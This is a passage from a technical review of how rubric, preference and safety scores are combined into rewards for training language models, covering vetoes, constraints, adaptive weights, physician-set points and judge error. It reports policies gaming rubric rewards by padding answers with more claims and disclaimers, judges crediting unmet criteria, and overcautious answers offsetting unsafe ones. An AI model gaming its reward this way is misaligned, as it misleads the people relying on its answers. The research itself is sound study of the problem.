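A justified veto can also weaken the rest of the training signal. Suppose seven responses to a prompt have scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, centred on 0.8, and a veto sets the eighth to zero. The standard deviation of the group rises to about 0.27. Under GRPO, the advantage gap between two good responses whose scores differ by 0.05 then shrinks from one point to about a fifth of a point. The update mostly discourages the vetoed response, which may be what the designer wants early in training. If all eight responses fail the check, every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing from the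 prompt.

The minimum rule takes the same idea furthest:

R = the lowest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ

When the reward is the minimum score, a high score on one criterion cannot make up for a low score on another, and only improving the worst score raises the reward. The rule picks the balanced answer in the three-answer example. But it needs scores on a common scale, and one criterion that the policy cannot meet can determine the reward for every response. In medical training with Qwen3-4B, *RuACT* (2026) classified 25% of the criteria on individual prompts as unreachable, meaning that ordinary responses did not meet them. If unreachable criteria were spread at random, about seven in eight rubrics with seven criteria would contain at least one. With pass-or-fail marks, the minimum for those rubrics would always be zero.

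### All-or-nothing groups

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a compromise called ProRubric, which applies the all-or-nothing rule within small groups of criteria and adds up the groups:

group score = 1 if the response meets every criterion in the group, otherwise 0

R = (sum of group weight × group score) / (sum of group weights)

Before training, a language model sorts the criteria in each rubric into two to five groups. For medical triage, the groups cover ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding what the patient should do next. Each group also has a "failure clause", which cancels the group's credit for an error such as delaying urgent care.

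Suppose a policy meets two criteria in a group 90% of the time each and a third 30% of the time. If the three are independent, a small improvement on the third raises the expected reward three times as much as the same improvement on either of the others (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, against 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27). In a plain sum with equal weights, all three improvements would count equally. Meeting one criterion in a group that the policy otherwise fails earns almost nothing, which removes most of the reward for meeting scattered easy criteria.

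The researchers compared several ways of scoring the medical rubrics.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, judge's overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric, with rewritten groups and failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, everything in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

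Grouping the unaltered criteria raised appropriateness by almost nine points, so the summing method accounts for a substantial part of the damage, but not all of it. Even ProRubric remained 17 points below the untrained model, and its responses were still more than three times as long. The reward is a sum across groups, so adding material can still raise it.

A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within each group of criteria did about as well (36.3), which suggests that strictness itself was not the main advantage. In all the successful versions, the judge never scores a criterion on its own and then adds that score to the total. With all the criteria in one group, the responses in about two-thirds of the sampled response groups received identical rewards, which probably explains the lower coverage.

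All the rewards in this comparison were automated. The grader for the final results was also a language model, although it applied criteria that physicians had written. When two language models compared answers without any rubric, they disagreed about whether ProRubric's policy was better than the untrained model.

### Keeping one score above a floor

Vetoes apply to individual responses. A constraint usually applies to the policy's average:

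maximise average s₁, subject to average s₂ ≥ c

A designer might maximise the rubric score while keeping the human-preference score above a floor c, or the other way round. The usual method converts the constraint into a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which the training program adjusts:

R = s₁ + λ × (s₂ − c)

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + step size × (c − average s₂)

If the average of s₂ is below the floor, λ rises and s₂ counts for more in the next updates. If the average is above the floor, λ falls, possibly to zero, so there is no reward for exceeding the floor by a wide margin. At any moment the reward is an ordinary weighted sum. The designer chooses the floor, and the program adjusts λ.

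Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this method to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They collected separate human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the first and a "cost model" on the second. Reinforcement learning raised helpfulness while the multiplier kept the average cost below a limit.

A floor needs a score with a meaningful zero, which a Bradley-Terry preference model does not have. Dai and colleagues therefore also used labels that marked each response as safe or unsafe, so that positive costs indicated harm and negative costs safety. Using a human-preference score as a floor under automated grading likewise requires information beyond comparisons to set the zero.

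In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints as ceilings on automated scores. They trained a dialogue model on a combination of these scores and found that raising each one helped only up to a point, after which the conversations got worse by their evaluation measure. That point depended on the other scores. They therefore used multipliers to stop training from pushing a score beyond it. Their method requires a trusted measure of quality to locate the ceilings, and human judgment could provide one.

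Constraints fail differently from fixed weights. If the policy can't reach the floor, the multiplier λ keeps rising until s₂ dominates the score. λ also reacts with a delay, so the policy may swing between neglecting s₂ and overemphasising it.

Constraints on average scores have a further weakness, because a policy can meet them by mixing answers that score above and below the floor. In the three-answer example, suppose the designer maximises the human-preference score with a floor of 0.5 on the average rubric score. The best policy writes the leaflet three times in seven and the warm answer the other four. It meets the floor exactly and averages 0.60 on human preference, compared with 0.50 for the balanced answer. So this constraint doesn't produce the balanced answer either, and more than half of the patients receive the warm but thin answer.

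Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Overly cautious answers to some prompts can offset unsafe answers to others and keep the average within the limit. Their method instead applies the limit to every prompt and penalises each prompt that exceeds it. This moves constrained training closer to a veto, although the size of a violation still matters.

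### Weights that follow what remains to be learned

A designer can also change the weights on purpose during training. Some designs follow a fixed schedule, such as gradually lowering the weight of an overall judgment. *Focal Reward* recalculates the weights from the current responses so that criteria with more room for improvement count for more.

The method has two steps. First, it estimates how well the better responses in a group already meet each criterion:

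P = weighted average score on the criterion / highest possible score

Responses with higher total rewards count for more in this average. The second step adjusts the designer's original weight:

new weight = original weight × (1 − P + ε)^γ

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the weights above zero, and γ, which the researchers set to 2, controls how strongly the weights move. The program then rescales the weights to keep their total the same. If two criteria start with equal weights and have P values of 0.9 and 0.6, the factors are about 0.01 and 0.16, so the harder criterion gets roughly 94% of the weight.

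The researchers compared this method with fixed rules on three models, using six benchmarks. Four were general benchmarks of chat, writing and emotional intelligence, one covered difficult science questions, and one covered health. A language model supplied all the scores, and GPT-4o supplied the preset weights. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
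|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Minimum | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Uniform weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Preset weights | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Moving weights, from uniform | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |
| Moving weights, from preset | 45.3 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

Results with uniform and preset weights differed by less than one point for each model, and uniform weights were slightly ahead on the smallest. The program compared responses in pairs and recorded wins and losses, with only two sizes of win. This may partly explain the small difference, because a change of weights mattered only if it reversed a comparison or moved a margin across the threshold between the two sizes. Even after the moving weights had shifted the emphasis considerably, about 70% of outcomes stayed the same.

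Vetoes and minimum rules scored about three to five points lower than the plain sums. On the largest model, both lowered the score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, from 63.4 before training to 57.5 with the veto and 61.1 with the minimum. This is good evidence against using such rules as the main way to train general quality. It is weaker evidence against using them to prevent rare and serious failures, because these benchmarks mainly measure the quality of ordinary answers. It is also consistent with the success of all-or-nothing groups in medicine, where each response could still earn credit for several separate groups.

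Moving weights scored 1.4 to 2.5 points higher than the better fixed sum. An ablation on the smallest model suggests that the movement itself produced the gain. When the researchers calculated the new weights once and then froze them, the average on the four general benchmarks was 46.0, compared with 48.6 for the full method and 46.1 for uniform weights, so freezing removed the entire gain.

Moving weights helped most on criteria that the untrained model had found hard, as the designers intended. For the smallest model on general prompts, the pass rate on these criteria was 47.4%, compared with 39.2% under preset weights, while the rate on easy criteria barely changed (88.6% and 88.2%). Responses were also about a fifth shorter. This drop in length may have other causes, but it fits the explanation that a fixed sum keeps rewarding elaboration on criteria the policy already meets.

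*Focal Reward* also supports moving weights with a proof that the disadvantage of fixed weights grows with the variation in remaining headroom across criteria, and disappears if every criterion has the same headroom. The proof assumes that a criterion's useful training signal increases with its headroom. But a criterion may have plenty of headroom because it is badly worded or beyond the model's ability, and the formula would still raise its weight.

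Criteria that the policy nearly always meets carry the opposite risk. Suppose seven of eight responses avoid a dangerous recommendation and one makes it. If the better responses are all safe, P could be about 0.95, which multiplies the weight by 0.0025. A style criterion with a P of 0.5 would have its weight multiplied by 0.25, a hundred times as much, and could outweigh the dangerous recommendation. The stable average on easy criteria does not rule out such failures, because one in a thousand hardly changes an average. A veto on the dangerous recommendation would protect against this without affecting the other weights.

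Zhi and colleagues use a different signal in SPARD. They move weight toward measures that are improving reliably:

reliable gain = change in (average score − β × spread)

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(η × reliable gain)

The spread is a running standard deviation, so a noisy measure has to improve more to count as a gain. SPARD updates the weights every four steps. At its setting of η = 3, a reliable gain of 0.05 multiplies a weight by about 1.16 before rescaling. SPARD also rebalances the training data, giving more influence to the kinds of prompt on which responses differ most in the currently favoured measures.

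Compared with equal fixed weights, SPARD raised the seven-benchmark average from 48.5 to 50.0 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 62.2 to 63.7 on Qwen3-8B. The ablation, which averages results over five benchmarks, gives a rough estimate of how much each part of the method contributed.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 55.9 | 67.0 |
| Moving weights only | 56.5 | 67.4 |
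| Rebalanced data only | 57.2 | 68.6 |
| Both | 58.0 | 68.9 |

Moving the weights alone added about half a point, while rebalancing the data added more than a point. The half-point gain is close to what chance could produce. As in OpenAI's experiments with rule-based rewards, the mix of prompts mattered at least as much as the weights.

If a hard criterion showed no progress, the formula in *Focal Reward* would increase its weight because there is room for improvement, whereas SPARD would shift weight to measures that are rising. Each method beat fixed weights in its own experiments, but the experiments used different models, criteria and benchmarks, so they do not show which principle is better. Zhi and colleagues acknowledge that their combination is still linear. At any single step, both methods rank responses by a weighted sum, so neither could put the balanced answer first in the three-answer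 example.

Neither method can get a signal from a criterion on which all the responses score the same. *RuACT* found that 25% of medical criteria were unreachable and another 36% were saturated, meaning that every response already met them, so changing the weights would not have affected the ranking on about three in five criteria. RuACT therefore changes the responses and the criteria. Including an unreachable criterion in the prompt raised the share of the untrained model's responses that met it from 1% to 91%. The policy learns from a response produced this way if that response outscores every ordinary one. For a saturated criterion, RuACT writes narrower versions, keeps those on which the current responses differ, and divides the original weight among them. RuACT outperformed reweighting on four medical and scientific benchmarks.

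## How weights are chosen and why some criteria dominate

Methods that adjust weights during training still need starting values. Many designers give one criterion several times the weight of any other, usually to prevent a response that fails the most important criterion from earning a high score by meeting all the others.

### When minor criteria outvote a vital one

Suppose a rubric has one criterion for accuracy and five for style, each with a weight of 1. A wrong but polished answer meets the five style criteria and scores 5/6, while a correct but plain answer scores 1/6. If the accuracy weight is raised to 5, the two answers tie at 5/10. With a weight of 6, the correct answer wins by 6/11 to 5/11.

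Accuracy has strict priority if every accurate response outscores every inaccurate one. With pass-or-fail marks, this requires:

accuracy weight > sum of all the other weights

An accurate response will always score higher than an inaccurate one if the weight on accuracy is large enough for the hardest case, in which the accurate response fails every other criterion and the inaccurate one passes them all.

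A strict ranking of all the criteria needs much larger weights, because each weight must exceed the sum of all the lighter ones. The smallest whole numbers that work are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With ten criteria, the heaviest needs a weight of 512 out of a total of 1,023, and the lightest is worth about 0.1% of the score. Partial credit requires even larger gaps between weights. If a grader gives one response 0.9 for accuracy and another 0.8, the accuracy weight must be more than ten times the sum of the others to guarantee that the first response scores higher.

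A gate can enforce priority without such large numbers. The method in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* cancels the reward if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more get only partial marks. Additional criteria count only for responses that pass.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a question about the capital of France. Under equal weights, a response that names the wrong city outscores one that answers "Paris" because the wrong response has a heading and a friendly closing. In the second example, a thin answer about opening hours wins because three overlapping criteria reward the same recommendation.

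Fixed budgets for each category limit this effect. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, splitting a category into more criteria does not increase its total weight. When all 129 criteria apply, the weights run from 0.08% for the right file extension to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation. The heaviest criterion counts about 130 times as much as the lightest, but the other criteria combined far outweigh it.

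Long rubrics also make it harder to learn about any one criterion. In an informal analysis, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) finds that the information a single overall comparison gives about one of K equally weighted criteria is roughly proportional to 1/K², so doubling the number of criteria would cut that information to about a quarter.

### Unequal costs and ranked duties

A wrong dose can injure a patient, while a stiff tone only annoys one. If a designer considers one wrong dose as bad as twenty stiff answers, weighting correct doses 20 to 1 over tone gives the policy the same trade-off. Raising the share of correct doses by one percentage point then adds as much to the average reward as raising the share of well-toned answers by twenty points. This justifies a large weight but not strict priority. A designer who would not accept a wrong dose for any number of well-toned answers needs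 a veto or a gate.

Weighting scales can blur the difference between critical and nice-to-have features. Under the instructions for *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, rubric writers weight criteria from −3 to +3. A weight of +3 means that a response without the feature is "fundamentally flawed or incomplete", and +1 means the feature is nice to have. When the weights are summed, four nice-to-have features (+4) outweigh one critical feature (+3).

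How serious an error is also depends on the request. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained tool-using agents with different weights for harmful, sensitive and benign tasks.

| Dimension | Harmful tasks | Sensitive tasks | Benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use safety | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Argument safety | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Response safety | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness | 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

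Helpfulness has two-thirds of the weight on a benign task if all four dimensions apply. However, 2,000 of the 2,353 training tasks (85%) were harmful, and helpfulness had no weight in those. Qwen3-8B's average risk score over four safety tests fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while its score on a general tool-use test fell from 83.7% to 79.5%.

A written specification can also rank duties, for instance because a law requires some of them. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, built a reward model that takes a safety specification as input along with each response. Under the strict specification, it rated 84.3% of responses that broke a single category of rule as unsafe. Deleting the relevant rule lowered this share by only 12.5 percentage points, while replacing it with explicit permission lowered it by 70.8 points. When the specification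 didn't mention a rule, the model mostly kept the priorities from its training, so a designer who removes a duty from the text may not remove it from the reward.

There is little evidence that weighting criteria differently by rank changes the policy much. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), whose policy also writes its own rubrics, gives mandatory rules and recommended principles separate weights. In its ablation, these weights were only marginally better than equal ones.

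### When the grader is unreliable

Some criteria should get more weight because the grader judges them more reliably. If criteria matter equally and vary independently, the best linear estimate of total quality multiplies each mark by its reliability, which is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between responses. A criterion with half its variance due to noise should therefore get half the weight of one with noise-free marks.

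Grading errors also directly reduce a criterion's influence by narrowing the gap between the average marks of responses that truly meet it and those that don't. With Mistral-7B giving pass-or-fail marks, Fan and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.71 (a perfect grader's would be 1) and a standard deviation of about 0.37 across criteria.

*RubricsTree* (2026) applies the reliability argument by training a health agent only on criteria about which a panel of physicians strongly agreed. Even on such criteria, the accuracy of LLM graders varies. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's marks with 60,896 physician labels. On a balanced accuracy measure, the model scored 0.62 and the average physician 0.65. The model scored above the physician average in three of seven themes and fell furthest below it on complex responses.

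Weighting criteria by how reliably they are judged can conflict with weighting them by how much harm errors do. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate attributes. When two judges chose different overall winners, they agreed on which response was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. Random answers would agree about half the time. Weighting by reliability alone would therefore reduce the weight on accuracy, even though the harm done by factual errors gives it one of the best claims to dominate the score.

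Giving accuracy a large weight anyway magnifies the grader's errors. In the six-criterion example, a false pass on accuracy adds 0.17 to the score under equal weights and 0.55 when accuracy has a weight of 6. The larger weight therefore rewards the policy much more for text that merely looks accurate. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes one such error, "vacuous credit", in which the judge gives a high mark to a response that lacks the required information. Its remedy bases scores on evidence in the response and adapts the weights of groups of criteria to the policy's observed errors. If failing a criterion has serious consequences and the criterion is hard to grade, improving the grader probably helps more than increasing the weight.

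A dominant criterion also provides no training signal once every response meets it. If the rubric is the only reward, the style criteria then determine the ranking, which is what a designer who puts accuracy first would want. But when the rubric is combined with a human-preference score, the dominant criterion's weight still reduces the rubric's influence relative to that score. In this example, an accuracy weight of 6 cuts the rubric's remaining influence almost in half compared with equal weights.

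### Points from physicians

The best-known expert weights are those of HealthBench, whose 5,000 clinical conversations come with criteria written by physicians. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for undesirable behaviour. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives the scoring rule:

score = (sum of points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points available)

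*OPD Before RL* (2026) quotes a HealthBench user whose neck is sore from leaning over a phone. The rubric gives 9 points for direct advice on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It deducts 5 for not advising the user to seek professional help if symptoms such as tingling or numbness develop or worsen.

If these were the only criteria, a response with the posture advice and the suggestion about calls but no warning would score (9 + 6 − 5)/15, or 0.67. A response with the posture advice and the warning but nothing about calls would score 9/15, or 0.60. Many doctors would probably prefer the second. Each weight looks reasonable alone, but adding the weights also ranks combinations that the physician may never have considered.

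Negative points can push a response's total score below zero. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* raises negative totals to zero, while *OPD Before RL* keeps them. Raising them to zero can give a mildly bad response and a dangerous one the same reward, so training doesn't reward the policy for replacing the dangerous response with the mildly bad one.

Mahmoud and colleagues credit a response for each fault it lacks, which avoids negative scores. If T is the response's net points, P the total of the positive points and N the total size of the negative ones, the score changes from T/P to (T + N)/(P + N). The order of responses to a prompt stays the same, and so do GRPO's advantages if the rubric is the only reward. But the larger denominator reduces the spread of the scores, by a quarter in the neck example, so the rubric has less influence on the combined score when a designer adds a human-preference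 score at a fixed weight.

Fan and colleagues compared a benchmark's official weights with equal weights in ten settings, pairing each of two judges with five ways of converting marks into a total. The official weights ranked more groups of responses exactly right than equal weights did in four settings, fewer in four, and the same number in two. This is weak evidence against expert weights, because the "right" order was defined by how many criteria each response met. Weights learned with a hinge loss, as in OpenAI's rule-based rewards, did better than equal weights in nine settings. Since the target only counted criteria, the learned weights probably helped by correcting for the judge's uneven marks rather than by identifying which criteria mattered most.

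### Weights from a language model

Having experts assign points is expensive, so many developers ask a language model to weight the criteria for each prompt. Loye and colleagues compared a fixed set of weights with weights that a judge generated for each task. With the fixed weights, the three models tested scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety, and between 1.0 points lower and 0.8 points higher on tool use. The researchers kept the fixed weights, which are also easier to reproduce. In their system, programs check every type of criterion except whether the agent refused, so the result may not extend to rubrics that need more judgment.

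For these agents, removing a dimension made more difference than whether a judge or a fixed table set its weight. Training Qwen3-8B without response safety lowered its safety score by 12.0 points, and training it without tool-use safety lowered that score by 5.7. Training it without argument safety raised the safety score by 6.2 points but lowered the tool-use score by 3.8.

Yang and colleagues suspected that models have difficulty weighing a whole list of criteria at once, so they asked GPT-4.1 which criterion in each pair was more important for a prompt, then asked again with the order reversed to check for consistency. If both answers favour the same criterion, it should have α times the weight of the other, where α is a number chosen in advance. Otherwise the two should have equal weights. They then put these ratios in a matrix and took the weights from its principal eigenvector, which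 reproduces all the ratios if they are consistent with one another and otherwise gives a compromise.

On six sets of response pairs with known preferences, scoring with equal weights identified the preferred response 73.0% of the time on average. Accuracy was 73.2% with weights assigned directly by GPT-4.1, 74.5% with coarse importance labels like those of Gunjal and colleagues, and about 75.7% with Yang and colleagues' pairwise method. Yang and colleagues chose α separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated their method's accuracy. However, its average on four of the benchmarks was higher than the strongest alternative's at every α they tried of 2 or more. The method needs 90 questions per round for a rubric with ten criteria.

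Even perfect comparisons would not guarantee strict priority. If accuracy beats each of five equally important style criteria and α is 3, accuracy gets 3/8 of the weight and style gets 5/8, so the wrong but polished answer still gets the higher score. The pairwise questions establish only that accuracy is more important than each style criterion, not that it is more important than all of them together.

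### Weights fitted to people's choices

A developer can also infer weights from overall choices between responses. An early example for language models is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues published in 2024. It scores a response on several attributes, and a small "gating" network sets their weights for each prompt. The weights can favour safety on one prompt and detail on another, so a designer has no single list of weights to inspect.

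Cao and colleagues used a simpler model with one weight per attribute:

P(judge prefers A) = sigmoid(b + sum of wₖ × dₖ)

Here dₖ records which response the judge rated as having more of attribute k, wₖ is the fitted weight, and b is a constant. The weights describe the priorities implicit in a judge's choices. They were stable when the researchers refitted them on different halves of the data, but they varied between judges, with an average correlation of about 0.6. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Apart from two judges with a strong bias towards one response position, pairs of judges agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons even when they chose different winners, so much of their disagreement was about which attributes mattered more.

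The researchers then kept each judge's attribute marks and fitted new weights to the reference labels of 17 datasets. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Reweighting did better than fine-tuning on all four judges compared when each dataset had 256 labels, but fine-tuning did better on three of the four when all the training labels were used. The reference labels came from people in nine datasets, from AI in two and from benchmarks in six. The researchers did not train a policy with the resulting scores.

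Fitted weights inherit the biases of whoever supplied the labels. The preferred response tends to be the more verbose one in Nectar, a dataset with AI labels, but the less verbose one in the PPE Best-of-K benchmark. Weights fitted to Nectar would therefore reward length, while weights fitted to PPE Best-of-K would penalise it. Human labels can also introduce bias. For example, weights fitted to the OpenAI annotators who favoured a US suicide hotline number would reward that number for users everywhere.

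People also disagree with one another about priorities. In Cao and colleagues' study, seven human raters agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall choices. The sample was small and deliberately difficult, consisting of 21 cases selected because models disagreed about them. Still, a single set of weights fitted to such raters would average their priorities and might not match any one rater's.

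Human choices can determine the criteria instead of the weights. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposed criteria that explained individual preferences, revised any that led a judge to choose the wrong response, and discarded redundant ones. With criteria learned from 70 comparisons, a Qwen3-8B judge scored 80.9% on the benchmark RewardBench 2, compared with 78.2% for a preference reward model of the same size trained on 26 million comparisons.

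### Less weight for scattered ratings

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, set weights without fitting them to preferences at all. They had Llama3-70B-Instruct rate responses on ten safety rules, then measured how often each rule gave the higher rating to the response that people had preferred. Rules with more evenly scattered ratings did worse. The measure of scatter is entropy:

H = −sum of p × log p

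where p is the share of responses that receive each rating. Entropy is zero if all ratings are the same and highest if every rating is equally common. Its correlation with accuracy across the ten rules was −0.84 on one set of human preferences and −0.96 on another. ENCORE therefore sets each rule's weight in proportion to e^(−H/τ), where τ controls the strength of the penalty. At the default of τ = 2, the penalty is mild. On a ten-level scale, a rule with zero entropy would get only about 3.2 times the weight of one with maximum entropy.

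The theoretical argument considers what would happen if a developer did fit the weights to preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss. Each pair of responses would push a rule's weight by:

(1 − p) × (rating of preferred response − rating of rejected response)

Here p is the probability that the current weights give to the human choice. If a rule's ratings favour preferred and rejected responses equally often, the pushes on its weight cancel out, so a weight that starts near zero stays there. Li and colleagues conclude that fitting would also give high-entropy rules little weight.

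The proof concerns rules whose ratings don't separate good responses from bad ones, but a rule can have high entropy and still separate them. If preferred responses always received ratings from 6 to 10 and rejected ones from 1 to 5, with every rating equally common, entropy would be at its maximum and the rule would rank every pair correctly. Conversely, a rule that gives every response the same rating separates nothing, yet it has zero entropy and so gets the largest weight. The evidence for ENCORE is therefore the correlation observed in ten safety rules, and a developer should check that it holds for other kinds of criteria.

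The researchers tested the weights with two starting models on the safety tasks of RewardBench, which measure how often a reward model scores the right response above the wrong one.

| Weights | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| Equal | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| Gating network, as in ArmoRM | 86.0% | not reported |
| ENCORE | 88.5% | 83.1% |

On the first model, about three-quarters of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. On the second model, even random weights beat equal ones. Li and colleagues did not train a policy, so they showed better ranking of existing responses but did not test behaviour after training.

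### How much the exact numbers matter

The gating network needed extra training but beat equal weights by only half a point. This fits *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), in which the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that equal weights often predict outcomes about as well as fitted ones, provided that the analyst chooses relevant measures, knows whether a high or low value of each is better, and puts them on a common scale. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, which do not recur in new cases.

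Weights matter most when doing well on one criterion tends to mean doing badly on another. Suppose two standardised criteria have a correlation of 0.6. A score that weights them equally and a score that weights them 4 to 1 then have a correlation of 0.96, so they rank most responses alike. The correlation between the two scores falls to 0.86 if the criteria are uncorrelated and to 0.69 if the criteria have a correlation of −0.5.

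Dawes's finding that equal weights can be adequate applies only partly to reinforcement learning. Dawes studied predictions about existing cases, whereas a policy generates new responses and is trained to favour those that score well. If polish is easier to achieve than accuracy, training under equal weights can produce more responses that are polished but wrong, which weakens the correlation between polish and accuracy that made equal weights adequate at the start.

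Training experiments with automated marks give mixed results on whether unequal weights help. In *Focal Reward*, equal weights did about as well as preset ones from GPT-4o. When Yang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models, their pairwise weights beat equal ones by 2.7 to 4.5 points on AlpacaEval, after a correction for response length. The way each team obtained its weights may explain part of the difference. In Yang and colleagues' ranking tests, weights that a model assigned directly were hardly better than equal ones. Averaging several such assignments produced gains of 1.4 to 3.7 points in training, which suggests that a single assignment is mostly too noisy to help.

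## What graded criteria miss and what an overall judgment adds

Weights only change the relative importance of criteria already in the rubric. If no criterion covers padding or invented facts, no choice of weights will penalise them, but a holistic score could. Whether a composite reward needs a holistic score is a separate question from whether people or a language model should provide it. Nearly all the training evidence so far comes from scores provided by language models.

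### Judge error and incomplete rubrics

A policy's rubric score can rise for two reasons even when its answers don't improve. The judge may credit criteria that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important, so that even a perfect judge would reward the wrong response. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to separate these causes. To measure judge error, they kept the rubrics fixed and compared the training judge's marks with those of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). To look for gaps in the rubrics, they had the same three models compare responses with and without the rubric.

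During training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three frontier models rejected rose with the weak judge but not with the strong one. Training against the weak judge produced about seven times as many of these wrong credits, although the two judges had differed less before training. On the untrained policy's responses, the weak judge agreed with the frontier majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge on 92% of both. A more capable policy didn't solve the problem, since the share of wrong credits in the medical run rose by about 25 percentage points whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

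Both judges made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions. In 36% of the errors, they treated a partly met requirement as fully met. In another 35%, they credited something the response only implied or left unsupported, and in the rest they accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. A stronger judge therefore makes fewer errors, but of the same kinds.

The frontier models are an imperfect reference. On a separate set of responses that medical and science experts had marked, they scored between 79 and 82 out of 100 on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. The strong training judge scored 80, and the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong judge therefore matched the experts about as well as the frontier models did, so some of the credits it gave and they rejected may have been correct.

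### Better by the rubric, worse overall

The medical policy trained with the strong judge gave a more surprising result. When the frontier models graded with the rubric, they preferred the trained policy's response to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When they compared responses without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 of the 500 prompts, and on 70% of those, the majority chose the trained policy's response with the rubric but the original model's without it.

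The judges without a rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, perhaps because the rubrics mostly rewarded responses for what they included. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% rewarded being correct or avoiding a fault. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6%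 to 60.4%, although the safety rating fell slightly.

Because faults carry so little weight, adding a sentence can raise the score and rarely lowers it. Responses in this run grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. When the researchers followed individual prompts through training, responses that met more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met. This suggests that the policy made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

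Judge error and the incomplete rubric both contributed to the decline. In medicine, the overall rating fell by about 2.3 points with the weak judge and about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by about 1.7 and 0.3 points, respectively. Using the strong judge therefore removed more than half of the decline in medicine and about four-fifths in science. The strong judge also made mistakes, so the rubric does not account for all of the remaining decline. The science policy trained with the strong judge did best, but it won only 37.6% of comparisons with its original model when the judge had no rubric.

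The prompt for the judges without a rubric listed the five qualities in the table and told them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. These instructions are reasonable for medicine, but they target the faults that the trained policy had developed. A judge with a plainer prompt might have penalized length less. Each configuration had only one training run. The link between the make-up of the rubrics and the decline is a correlation, and the researchers did not test it by training a policy on more balanced rubrics.

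The pattern was weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the same medical policy's overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on correctness and avoiding faults. That may explain why grading with and without the rubric agreed more often there, but not why the overall rating fell less, because the judges who gave that rating never saw the rubrics and the policy had not trained on them. A likelier reason for the smaller drop is that the policy's answers grew much less on HealthBench prompts, from about 2,100 to 3,400 characters.

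The study supports checking a rubric-trained policy with a holistic comparison. Language models made all the overall judgments, so the study does not show that people need to make that comparison.

### Putting an overall rating in the reward

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* tests an overall rating as part of the reward. A language model marks the response against a rubric and separately rates it from 0 to 10 without one. Programs check any exact requirements, such as a word limit. The researchers put every score on a scale from 0 to 1 and combine them:

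R = (rubric + checks + α × overall) / (2 + α)

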